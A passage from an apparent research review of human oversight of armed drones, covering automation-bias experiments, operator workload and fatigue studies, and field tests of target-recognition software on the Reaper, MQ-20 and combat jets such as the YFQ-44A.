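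Six people had no software. Another six had good software, which marked nine of the ten targets in each video and also two harmless vehicles. The remaining six had poor software, which marked six targets and five harmless vehicles. A mark was right 82 percent of the time with the good software and 55 percent with the poor software.

| Software | Targets found by participants |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
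| Poor | 94.6% |
| Good | 94.4% |

The software made no measurable difference. People with the poor version found far more targets than it marked, so they were not simply following it. False alarms were rare in all groups. These results count against the idea that people automatically defer to machines.

However, the task was so easy that people without help had little room to improve. Participants also had to watch every screen whether or not a mark appeared, so the software did not reduce the searching they had to do. An operator who looks at the video only after an alert depends on the software much more. The base rate was 4 percent, forty times as high as in the invented patrol over the farm road. An open tailgate is also far easier to recognise than hostile intent.

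In another of the four experiments, twenty-four participants searched one-minute clips of real drone video without help from software. They found about three-quarters of the targets whether they watched one video or four, but their average number of false alarms rose from 1.4 to 4.8. A test that reported only targets found would have missed this increase, which could endanger people in harmless trucks.

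Carretta and colleagues also compared two ways of controlling simulated munitions that search for their own targets. Twelve men identified targets from still images and authorised attacks. In manual mode, they controlled each munition separately. In the other mode, software coordinated the whole attack after they authorised it. With 16 targets, the software cut the average time from selecting the first target to authorising the attack from 105 seconds to 70. The participants hit about 12 high-priority targets in both modes and reported a lower workload with the software.

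Seventy seconds for 16 targets is a little over four seconds each. That may be enough to match a picture to a known list, especially if the participant had studied the pictures beforehand. But four seconds is not a sensible benchmark when the operator must also find out who is in the vehicle and who is nearby.

### When the machine disagrees

People may defer more when they are unsure. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues tested how people respond to a robot's advice about who was an enemy. More than 500 people took part in two experiments, one in person and one online. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had been. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding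 whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot disagreed at random, and participants changed their answers in most of those cases. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers only about half the time. The researchers had told them the robot could be wrong and shown them pictures of civilians and of the destruction after a drone strike, so participants had reasons to be careful.

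It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. People trusted a more human-like robot slightly more than the least human-like one, but many changed their minds even in response to the least human-like one. Making the interface look less human would therefore not solve the problem.

The design encouraged deference because participants had to rely on their memory of an image that had flashed past, and asking another observer is reasonable when memory is weak. An operator watching live video can look again, so the experiment is more relevant when the truck has gone under trees, the picture is poor, or the software reports something that the operator did not see.

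Students who sorted rectangles with a machine's help in Douer and Meyer's experiment made the opposite mistake, relying too little on a good machine. People can evidently trust a machine too much in one task and too little in another, so a single rate of automation bias would not describe an operator well.

Experience with AI may explain some of the variation. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified military aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

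If the same pattern holds for crews, a short introductory course could make them trust the software more before it makes them better at spotting its mistakes. The survey cannot prove this, because the researchers did not train anyone. They compared people who already differed in experience and may also have differed in education, age or interest in technology.

In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, Camacho, Bolton and colleagues (2023) tested whether people obeyed a human, a small robot or a computer voice that ordered them to fire. Five students, five officer cadets and four active-duty soldiers took part in a simulation inspired by work on smaller tank crews. Each participant made 54 decisions, had 20 seconds for each, and knew that the orders might be wrong.

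Participants recognised the enemy correctly at least 98 percent of the time and made the right decision about firing 93 to 97 percent of the time. The soldiers said aloud that they recognised when they should not shoot, but some fired anyway. One correctly identified an enemy soldier and shot him although he was unarmed, which broke the rules of the exercise. The university students mostly ignored the orders and decided for themselves.

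The experiment tested only 14 people in a simulation built in PowerPoint, so these percentages are weak evidence about soldiers in general. They also do not isolate how often people obeyed a wrong order, and the paper is inconsistent about which voice caused the highest workload. The soldiers' remarks are still useful because they show that a person can see the reason to hold fire and still shoot. Better pictures and clearer alerts would not have prevented that mistake, because the soldiers already had the information they needed.

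### Which remedies work in tests

Showing a confidence score is the simplest remedy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked online participants to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the AI's confidence helped participants rely on it more when it was more likely to be right. Their final decisions were no more accurate, partly because they and the AI struggled with the same cases.

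A confidence score on an alert would have the same limitation if the operator and the software were both relying on a single blurred image. A record of how often past alerts with that score were correct would be more useful, but someone would have to find out who was in the trucks those alerts flagged.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had online participants judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with the help of an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not add to that improvement, but they made participants more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

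An explanation can help when it makes a mistake easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard and the explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze alone. For the pickup, a box around the supposed rifle would let the operator check that part of the picture quickly. A fluent paragraph about the truck's "suspicious behaviour" would be harder to check and could easily sound convincing.

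Software can also ask for the operator's judgement before showing its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the advice and letting them decide whether to see it. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a programme office that chose a display based on crews' preferences could pick a less effective one.

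Holbrook and colleagues' participants also gave their own answer first, and most of them still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Recording a first judgement therefore offers limited protection if the person can change it immediately afterwards. A stricter rule would require more evidence, such as another camera angle, before anyone could approve an attack when the operator and the machine disagree. An aircraft that can circle for a day often has time to collect that evidence. The operator also can't form a fully independent judgement if the alert drew their attention to the truck.

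Planted errors give people practice at detecting a machine's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the computer fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely.

That result supports planting false alerts in training. On real patrols, however, each planted alert would take attention from real vehicles, and the system would have to ensure that approving one could not release a weapon. Operators might also learn to recognise the planted alerts. The strongest argument for using them on patrol is that the right answer is known, so commanders could measure how often an operator refuses a bad alert.

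In an experiment on screen size by Carretta and colleagues, 16 people watching four small videos averaged 3.25 false alarms, compared with 1.87 on larger screens. The researchers suggested having the operator or another person confirm each detection from a snapshot or short clip. They did not test this, and they warned that it could delay reports and cause more missed targets.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one by comparing two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the computer failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of mistake but not the first.

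Two people at the same console may both trust the computer, or each may expect the other to check. A reviewer who works separately, without seeing the software's score or the first operator's answer, should be more useful, for the same reason that independent looks helped in the formal model. The crew experiment did not test that arrangement, but it does suggest that simply requiring a second person's approval is not enough.

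### Whether professionals do better

Most of these participants were students, online volunteers or people without operational experience, and their mistakes killed nobody. Defenders of human approval can reasonably reply that a trained crew knows the equipment, is accountable for its decisions and has seen the effects of a missile strike. Such a crew might check an alert far more carefully than a student earning $10 an hour.

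Tests of professionals in other fields only partly support that reply. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning even though other instruments showed no sign of a fire, and some later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

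The false memories show that interviewing the crew can mislead people investigating a strike. An operator may sincerely remember seeing a rifle because the alert led them to expect one. Recordings of the screen and of what the operator did before approving are better evidence.

Radiologists also do work similar to checking alerts, since they look for rare and ambiguous signs in images. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent.

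Experience helped a great deal, but even the experts lost almost half of their accuracy. They were working with still images and no enemy, so time pressure and fear do not explain the drop. Military crews may do better or worse than radiologists. The MIT and tank-crew experiments included too few soldiers and officers to show which, and none of them had to judge from live video whether an unknown person was hostile.

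Machine errors are also probably much more frequent in experiments than in service, because researchers need enough of them to measure. Holbrook's robot therefore disagreed at random, and the MIT participants saw about five cancelled targets in an hour. An operator whose software has been right for months may be less prepared for its next mistake than a participant who has just seen several. If most alerts are false, as they can be when real targets are rare, the operator may instead learn to dismiss them, including a real one that shows men preparing an attack.

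The lack of real deaths could bias the results in either direction. In real operations, an operator may check again for fear of killing a farmer, or approve sooner for fear of losing friendly troops. No experiment can ethically recreate those stakes, but the armed forces could run much better tests than these. They could show serving crews recordings of patrols for which investigators later established who was in each vehicle, add the alerts the software would have sent, and count the wrongful approvals and refusals.

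## Experiments and crew surveys on operator workload

Most participants in the trust experiments worked for a short session and knew that another decision was coming, whereas an operator on a long patrol may wait half the night for an alert and then receive three at once. Boredom from the long wait could make the operator check less carefully, and simultaneous alerts could leave too little time to check each one.

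### What workload means and how researchers measure it

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, distinguishes taskload, the amount of work a job imposes, from workload, how busy the person feels. Two operators who face the same ten alerts can have different workloads if one is new to the job or slept badly.

Researchers usually measure workload by asking operators to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers average the six ratings. People normally fill it in after the task, so the ratings may not reflect a brief overload, such as two minutes when a truck appeared and the operator was overwhelmed.

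Researchers can also add a second, less important task, such as answering radio messages. If an operator takes longer and longer to answer, the main task is probably taking up more of their attention.

Sensors can track workload minute by minute. With mental effort, pupils tend to widen and the intervals between heartbeats to become more even. But pupils also respond to screen brightness, and hearts to heat, so some teams combine several signals. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) uses heart, breathing, eye, voice and muscle data to calculate a workload score from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload and less than 20 as underload.

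A simpler measure is busy time, the percentage of a mission that the operator spends actively doing something. Hart cites experiments in which performance got significantly worse above 70 percent. Busy time doesn't count time spent watching, which is most of the work on a quiet patrol. None of these measures tracks whether the operator's decisions are correct, so an operator can score in the comfortable range on any of them and still approve an attack on the wrong truck.

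### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Fan-out is an estimate of how many aircraft one person can handle:

fan-out = (time an aircraft can be left alone + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

Suppose each aircraft can patrol alone for nine minutes and then sends an alert that takes the operator one minute to check. The fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. While the operator checks one aircraft's alert, the other nine patrol alone.

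This works only if the alerts arrive one at a time. If three aircraft detect the same convoy and send alerts together, the operator can't start on the third for two minutes. In veto mode, with a 30-second countdown like the one in the MIT experiment, all three attacks could go ahead before the operator had finished checking the first alert.

Alerts that arrive at random cause queues even without a convoy. Suppose each aircraft sends an alert every ten minutes on average, at random times, and every check takes exactly one minute. If b is the share of time the operator is busy, queueing theory gives an average wait of b / (2 × (1 − b)) minutes.

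| Aircraft | Operator's busy time | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 70% | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With nine aircraft, a pickup travelling at 60 km/h would drive 4.5 kilometres before the operator opened the alert. The waits would be longer if some checks took much more time than others, as they would on a road where some trucks are obviously harmless and others are not. Keeping the operator busy no more than 70 percent of the time would allow seven aircraft instead of ten.

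Under the formula, the fan-out also rises when operators hurry, from 10 to 19 if they check each alert in 30 seconds instead of a minute. A programme office that wants more aircraft per person can therefore get them by giving operators less time for each one, and the estimate would not account for the extra mistakes.

The measured limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise varies with the task. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, cites limits of 16 missiles in one retargeting experiment and 17 aircraft in air traffic control. In both cases, people directed objects on a map, which is much less work than studying live video.

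Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, studied how many aircraft experienced military drone operators could supervise. Five operators first monitored the aircraft's engines and other systems. When they used a paper checklist, monitoring five aircraft exhausted them in less than an hour. When the researchers replaced the readings with a single status icon for each aircraft, the operators could supervise 15 to 17.

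Monitoring video was much harder. Ten operators each received three video feeds and had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three completed the four-minute scenarios with any success, and the other seven gave up. The figure of 15 aircraft per operator from this research applies to checking engines. The video result is the relevant one for decisions about who is in a truck, and even that task did not include deciding whether to attack.

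### Adding people or software when the operator is busy

Porat and colleagues compared a team of three operators with a single operator who had extra software tools; the team and the single operator each controlled three aircraft. The team missed 1 percent of the vehicles leaving a building, and the single operator missed 3 percent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with three and a half. With four aircraft, some single operators stopped watching one of the feeds.

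The repeated reports could mislead a commander deciding on a strike. If two operators report an armed pickup, the commander may take the second report as confirmation, even though both operators are describing the same blurred shape.

Another approach is adaptive automation, in which software takes over part of the work when the operator seems to be struggling. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested it in a simulated reconnaissance mission (*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, 2009). Participants identified targets seen by a drone, planned a ground robot's route, answered radio calls and watched for icons that moved on a map. Each target disappeared after six seconds.

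Some participants worked without help and some had target recognition software throughout. In a third condition, the software was adaptive and switched on only when a participant was missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of help reduced workload and improved awareness of the situation. The adaptive version reduced workload more than the permanent one, and participants were better at noticing changes with it.

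That is a good result for awareness of the wider scene, which an operator needs to see a child approaching the truck. But the targets were coloured symbols, red for enemy and yellow for unknown, so the experiment could not show how people handle a doubtful identification. An adaptive system on an armed aircraft would also start recommending targets when the operator had the least attention to spare for checking them. It would be safer for the software to take over navigation or radio messages, so that the operator had more time to examine the truck.

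A control station can also choose what to show based on where the operator is looking. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) describes a station that tracks the operator's gaze, suggests which aircraft to deal with next and turns the display red when five seconds remain. Thirty volunteers supervised six simulated aircraft through 170 reconnaissance and strike tasks. In the strike tasks, they searched a photograph for a marked target and chose "fire" or "abort".

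| | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in time | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 88.4% | 90.4% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and participants' pupils were smaller, which suggests a lower workload. The adaptive station helped people answer in time but did not make their answers more accurate. The number of tasks they failed to finish fell from about eight to about five, while the number they finished unsuccessfully stayed at about twelve. For an operator with several alerts waiting, that would mean fewer missed alerts but about as many mistaken approvals.

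### One person and a hundred robots

The largest field trials were part of DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at military training sites. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, a single "swarm commander" controlled each swarm by choosing a prepared plan and adjusting it. The commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors.

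Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold but that the commander still completed the missions. The university adds that each overload lasted only a few minutes, and IEEE Spectrum reports that 3 percent of all workload estimates showed overload.

Being overloaded 3 percent of the time is a greater concern for an operator making engagement decisions than for one managing deliveries or searching for survivors, because overload and alerts are likely to coincide. In a 12-hour shift, 3 percent is about 22 minutes. If the armed pickups appear during those minutes, a manageable workload during the rest of the shift is little evidence that the operator checked them carefully. The published results cover workload and mission completion, so they do not show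 how well a commander would judge individual targets.

Some people supervise many aircraft without strain. In the evaluation by Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing supervised simulated flights in one-hour sessions. The researchers aimed for 25 to 30 aircraft in the air in the easier sessions and 80 to 100 in the hardest. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions, even when other aircraft approached or the weather turned bad.

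This refutes the idea of a fixed limit, but six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the researchers go too far in concluding that it debunks the theory that more aircraft means worse performance. Wing's drones also handle most problems without human help. If a person must judge every suspicious truck that surveillance aircraft find, each added aircraft creates more work, however well it flies itself.

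Sudden changes in the number of drones may also affect operators. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of up to 24 drones and asked them to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. When the number of drones fell slightly between clips, participants reported a higher workload than when it stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. When the number rose by eight or more, they made more mistakes.

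The differences were modest, and the task was far simpler than a patrol. Still, an operator who has just taken over a colleague's aircraft or handled a burst of alerts may need a short pause before the next engagement decision.

### Directing drones from a cockpit

Air forces also want pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft while flying. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) put five professional military helicopter pilots in a simulated attack helicopter. The pilots, who averaged 2,265 flight hours, assigned 44 tasks to as many as seven drones. Messages occasionally prompted them to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it.

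The typical time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and between 0.54 and 0.80 seconds with three or more. The researchers had expected people to keep track of five to seven objects, but concluded that awareness appeared to fall with more than two drones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the experiment had too few pilots to establish a limit. The pilots also didn't have to fly the helicopter during the test, so they would have less attention for the drones on a real mission.

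Some pilots looked first at the wrong drone, often one they had used recently. This mistake is more worrying than losing a third of a second, which matters little. A pilot who confuses two drones could approve an attack by one after studying video from the other. A control station could reduce that risk by attaching the approval button to the image of the target and showing the target's position on a map beside the image.

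### Long, quiet missions

Hart studied low operator workload at MIT. Thirty-nine people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, and 30 produced usable data. The vehicles moved so slowly that one took almost an hour to cross the map. Four targets appeared, one in each hour, and at most two were hostile. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, phones and internet access, and cameras recorded what they did.

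The mission required operators to be busy less than 2 percent of the time. They were busy 11 percent of the time because they also revised plans and ordered searches when nobody had asked them to. Even so, they spent 44 percent of the mission completely distracted and only 34 percent concentrating on the screen. Concentration fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

Some participants performed well despite the boredom. The quiet missions produced both higher top scores and lower bottom scores than an earlier experiment in which people had much more to do. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed none. The top scorer concentrated for 75 percent of the time. The runner-up joined in a two-hour political argument but turned back to the screen about 84 times during it.

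The busier missions used for comparison lasted only ten minutes, so Hart could not separate the effect of having little to do from the effect of a four-hour mission. Participants also scored higher for finding and destroying targets quickly. They had to approve each missile launch, but a symbol on the screen showed whether the target was hostile. The experiment therefore shows that bored people may fail to notice or act on a target in time, but not whether they would approve a launch they should have rejected.

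The runner-up's success suggests that operators need not watch a screen constantly for 12 hours, and that short, regular checks may work better. Alerting software makes this approach easier, but nobody may be watching when an armed pickup passes without triggering an alert.

### What Predator and Reaper crews report

Real crews work longer shifts than Hart's participants and return the next day. Hart reports that drone pilots' shifts average 12 hours in the US Air Force and 8 in the Army. In a study of Predator crews that Hart cites, 92 percent of pilots reported moderate to total boredom, and even four hours at the controls caused fatigue. A former attack-jet pilot described much of the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out".

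For *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers*, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008) surveyed Predator crews after a schedule change intended to reduce fatigue. Forty percent of respondents reported a moderate to high likelihood of falling asleep in the control station while operating an armed aircraft. This is their own estimate rather than a count of actual incidents, but it makes a strong case for having a second person awake in the room.

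The larger surveys measure psychological distress. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members, an estimated response rate of 49 percent. About 11 percent reported high distress and 1.6 percent severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The crews complained most about staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours.

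An earlier survey, *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011), also linked burnout, a lasting exhaustion with the job, mainly to hours, shifts and staffing rather than to combat. Commanders can change all three. For example, a squadron with more people could shorten its shifts.

Half the crews in the 2014 survey did not answer, and they may differ from those who did. The most exhausted may have had no time to reply, or may have feared that admitting to symptoms would end their flying careers. The figures also depend on how researchers count cases. In *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) found that 4.3 percent of 1,084 crew members had a pattern of symptoms that matched the diagnostic criteria. They compared this with rates of 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from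 deployment.

*Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of conventional aircraft. The drone pilots had more mental health problems on record, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age, deployments and other factors. Unlike surveys, medical records don't depend on response rates, but they miss pilots who avoid seeing a doctor.

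These results do not support the popular view that drone crews are unusually traumatised, nor do they show that distance makes killing easy. Campo (2015), an Air Force officer, interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members for *From a Distance* and found that many had strong emotional reactions to strikes they had carried out remotely.

One likely reason is that crews may watch a person for days before an attack and stay to see the result. They may learn, for example, when the person takes their children to school. That knowledge could make the decision more accurate but also harder to bear. Or it could lead a crew that has spent three days looking for an insurgent to see everything the person does as suspicious. The surveys measured how crews felt, not what they decided, so they cannot show which effect is strongest.

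### Whether busy or tired operators decide differently

Few workload experiments include a decision to fire. In one, 101 college students each supervised four simulated aircraft for an hour with software that was right 80 percent of the time. Among other tasks, they had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse each weapon release after comparing degraded pictures of enemy and allied tanks. Half the students had about 6 tasks a minute and the other half about 14, but both groups received the same number of weapon requests. Some students worked in approval mode and others in veto mode.

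The busier students left more than twice as many requests unopened across the weapon and image-counting tasks. Their accuracy on these tasks was also slightly lower, at 77 percent compared with 81. On the weapon requests, they followed the software's advice less often than the less busy students, although the researchers had expected overloaded people to rely on it more. Unopened requests were therefore a greater danger in this experiment than busy people agreeing too readily with the software.

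Unopened requests are the bigger danger in veto mode, because the software carries out its own recommendation on them, and in this case that recommendation was wrong one time in five. Some of those errors would be failures to fire, but the rest would be wrongful attacks that no person had examined. Students in veto mode also left more requests unopened and followed the software slightly more often than students in approval mode, yet they did not report a lower workload.

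Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster and less accurately, and did not use all the information available. In Carretta's tests, people with more video feeds to watch raised more false alarms. Officials who examined a mistaken American strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010 also pointed to information overload.

There is much less evidence on tired operators. Sleep research gives good reason to expect slower reactions and more missed signals late in a night shift, and Hart's participants lost concentration within hours. But neither the crew surveys nor Hart's experiment measured whether tired operators approve more false alerts. Fatigue might make operators careless, or make experienced ones wary of their own judgement and more inclined to wait.

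Armed forces could investigate this with their own records by comparing, across the hours of a shift, how long operators spend on each alert, how often they ask for another view and how often they refuse. A fall in refusals towards dawn could also result from changes in road traffic, which alter the mix of alerts overnight. Planted alerts would allow a fairer test if commanders compared how the same operators handled them in the second and eleventh hours of a shift.

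## Field trials and wartime use of aircraft that recognise targets

Most participants in the trust and workload experiments judged coloured symbols, parked cars or still pictures. Field trials add weather, unreliable links and real aircraft, and in a war the enemy also tries to hide. Most accounts of the trials come from companies that sell the aircraft, and armed forces rarely publish their failures.

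### Recognition software on board the Reaper

Sending everything a Reaper records to the ground takes a lot of bandwidth, so engineers have tried putting the recognition software on the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's Agile Condor, in development since 2015, is a pod with a computer that searches the aircraft's camera and radar images for objects of interest. General Atomics announced in September 2020 that a Reaper had flown with it in North Dakota. According to FlightGlobal, the pod's job is to find and track targets and propose them to human commanders, which would leave the engagement decision with people.

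In Aviation Today (2020), Brad Boyd, an Army colonel at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the pod would let a Reaper that had lost contact with its ground station keep watching its targets instead of returning to base. He described the wider aim as "essentially autonomous tracking of whatever you want on the battlefield, theoretically". The president of General Atomics' aircraft division called the pod "proof positive" that the company could speed up decisions accurately. The company gave no recognition scores and, as The War Zone noted, did not say when the tests took place. Boyd expected the next year's tests to be classified.

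The centre's Smart Sensor project had a more independent test. Over four weeks in April and May 2022, Air Force test pilots flew it on a government-owned Reaper at a range in the western United States. Its core program, the "Brain", steers several sensors by itself, interprets what they detect and reports its observations without analysts on the ground. The general who had led the centre said the team completed "most of their technical objectives", according to CDAO (2022), the Pentagon office that took over the project. The office didn't list the objectives, so it is unclear whether the missed ones involved recognising targets.

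The colonel in charge of the Reaper programme wanted operators to supervise the aircraft and take manual control when a complex problem came up. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts expected people to end up in the same supervisory role with lethal weapons. But operators can only take over if they realise that there is a complex problem, such as working out who is in the back of a pickup.

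Smart Sensor was deployed to the Indo-Pacific for 90 days in 2023. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) describes the deployment as a success but gives no figures. It lists a further $94.8 million of work, expected to end in March 2026.

A spokesman told Defense Daily that the system could send processed data instead of raw video, and send images only when the software had detected something. This saves bandwidth but also limits which mistakes the operator can catch. Without continuous video, the operator has no chance to notice an armed pickup that the software missed, or to see men load shovels into a truck ten minutes before it triggers an alert.

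### A patrol, an alert and a confirmation

On 4 March 2026, General Atomics demonstrated a patrol by the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered relative of the Reaper, with the aircraft in California and its operator in Virginia. According to General Atomics (2026), the aircraft patrolled its zone by itself and limited its sensors' emissions. Separate command software combined data from other sensors, some of them in space, and detected an object of interest. It alerted the operator and recommended sending the aircraft to observe the object. After the operator confirmed, the aircraft's software planned the flight. When a new threat appeared on the way, that software changed the route without asking for approval, following priorities the operator had set.

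The operator approved surveillance, so a mistake would have wasted some fuel. Using the same exchange to authorise a missile strike would be approval mode, and wrongly approving the strike could kill someone. The alert included a recommendation, so the operator never had to form a judgement before seeing it. General Atomics does not report how long the operator took to answer or whether any alerts were false.

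General Atomics' accounts of two other exercises with the Avenger in early 2026 include even less about the people involved. *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger* (2026) claims that the software could make "independent decisions" in a mock engagement with a crewed jet. *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026) describes a February flight with the Air Force that tested infrared sensing and cooperative targeting.

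### Missile tests by the new combat jets

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Their first role is air combat, so they differ from surveillance aircraft that circle over a road for a day. But the Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032, and later aircraft may use similar controls.

Both CCA designs fired their first missile in 2026. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) covers the July test of Anduril's YFQ-44A and mentions earlier tests in Turkey and Australia. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) covers the November test of General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Turkish Minute (2025) carried the manufacturer Baykar's account of the Turkish test of its Kizilelma jet, and Boeing described the Australian test of its MQ-28 Ghost Bat.

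| Aircraft and date | Target | Where the target data came from | What the human did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, November 2025 | Jet-powered drone | Its own radar | Not described |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Jet-powered drone | A crewed fighter | An operator on a radar plane authorised the shot |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Simulated | A target track sent to its software | An operator ordered the attack |
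| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Not described | Not described | Not described in detail |

Nothing in these accounts suggests the software had to tell an enemy from a bystander. The YFQ-44A's target existed only as data, and the aircraft fired after receiving an order, so the test covered the steps from order to firing. The Kizilelma's radar, made by the Turkish company Aselsan, had to find and follow a real jet, which is harder. But the other aircraft in the demonstration were five Turkish F-16s and an Akinci drone that was filming it, so the radar did not have to pick out a hostile jet among airliners.

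The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

These statements are compatible if the pilot chooses one enemy jet and the aircraft handles the flying, timing and release. If the "parameters" could cover any aircraft of a certain type within a block of airspace, the CCA would be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, which suggests that the pilot chooses the specific jet, but the announcement does not define the parameters.

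Before the YFQ-42A fired its missile, the Air Force had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Human control depends on this precision, but it does not prevent the aircraft from carrying out a mistaken order.

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot gave broad instructions and the drone's software handled the manoeuvres and the simulated combat tasks. A pilot who is also flying a fighter will have less time to examine a target than a Reaper crew has. Having less time would be a serious weakness against a pickup truck, but it may be tolerable against an enemy jet that several radars have followed since take-off.

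In early 2026, weapons work on both CCA designs covered only air-to-air missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. Engineers have since checked that air-to-ground weapons fit on the YFQ-44A, so its pilots may one day also face the pickup problem.

### Turkish and Chinese aircraft

The Kizilelma has also attacked ground targets. Quwa's *KIZILELMA Strikes with ASELSAN’s TOYGUN in First Fully Indigenous Guidance Test* describes a test in late June 2026 in which the aircraft found a fixed target with its own camera and destroyed it with two guided bombs. Baykar's *Kizilelma Successfully Completes First Firing Tests from Its Internal Weapons Bay* (2026) reports direct hits on "designated targets" in July, but does not identify who designated them or who approved the release.

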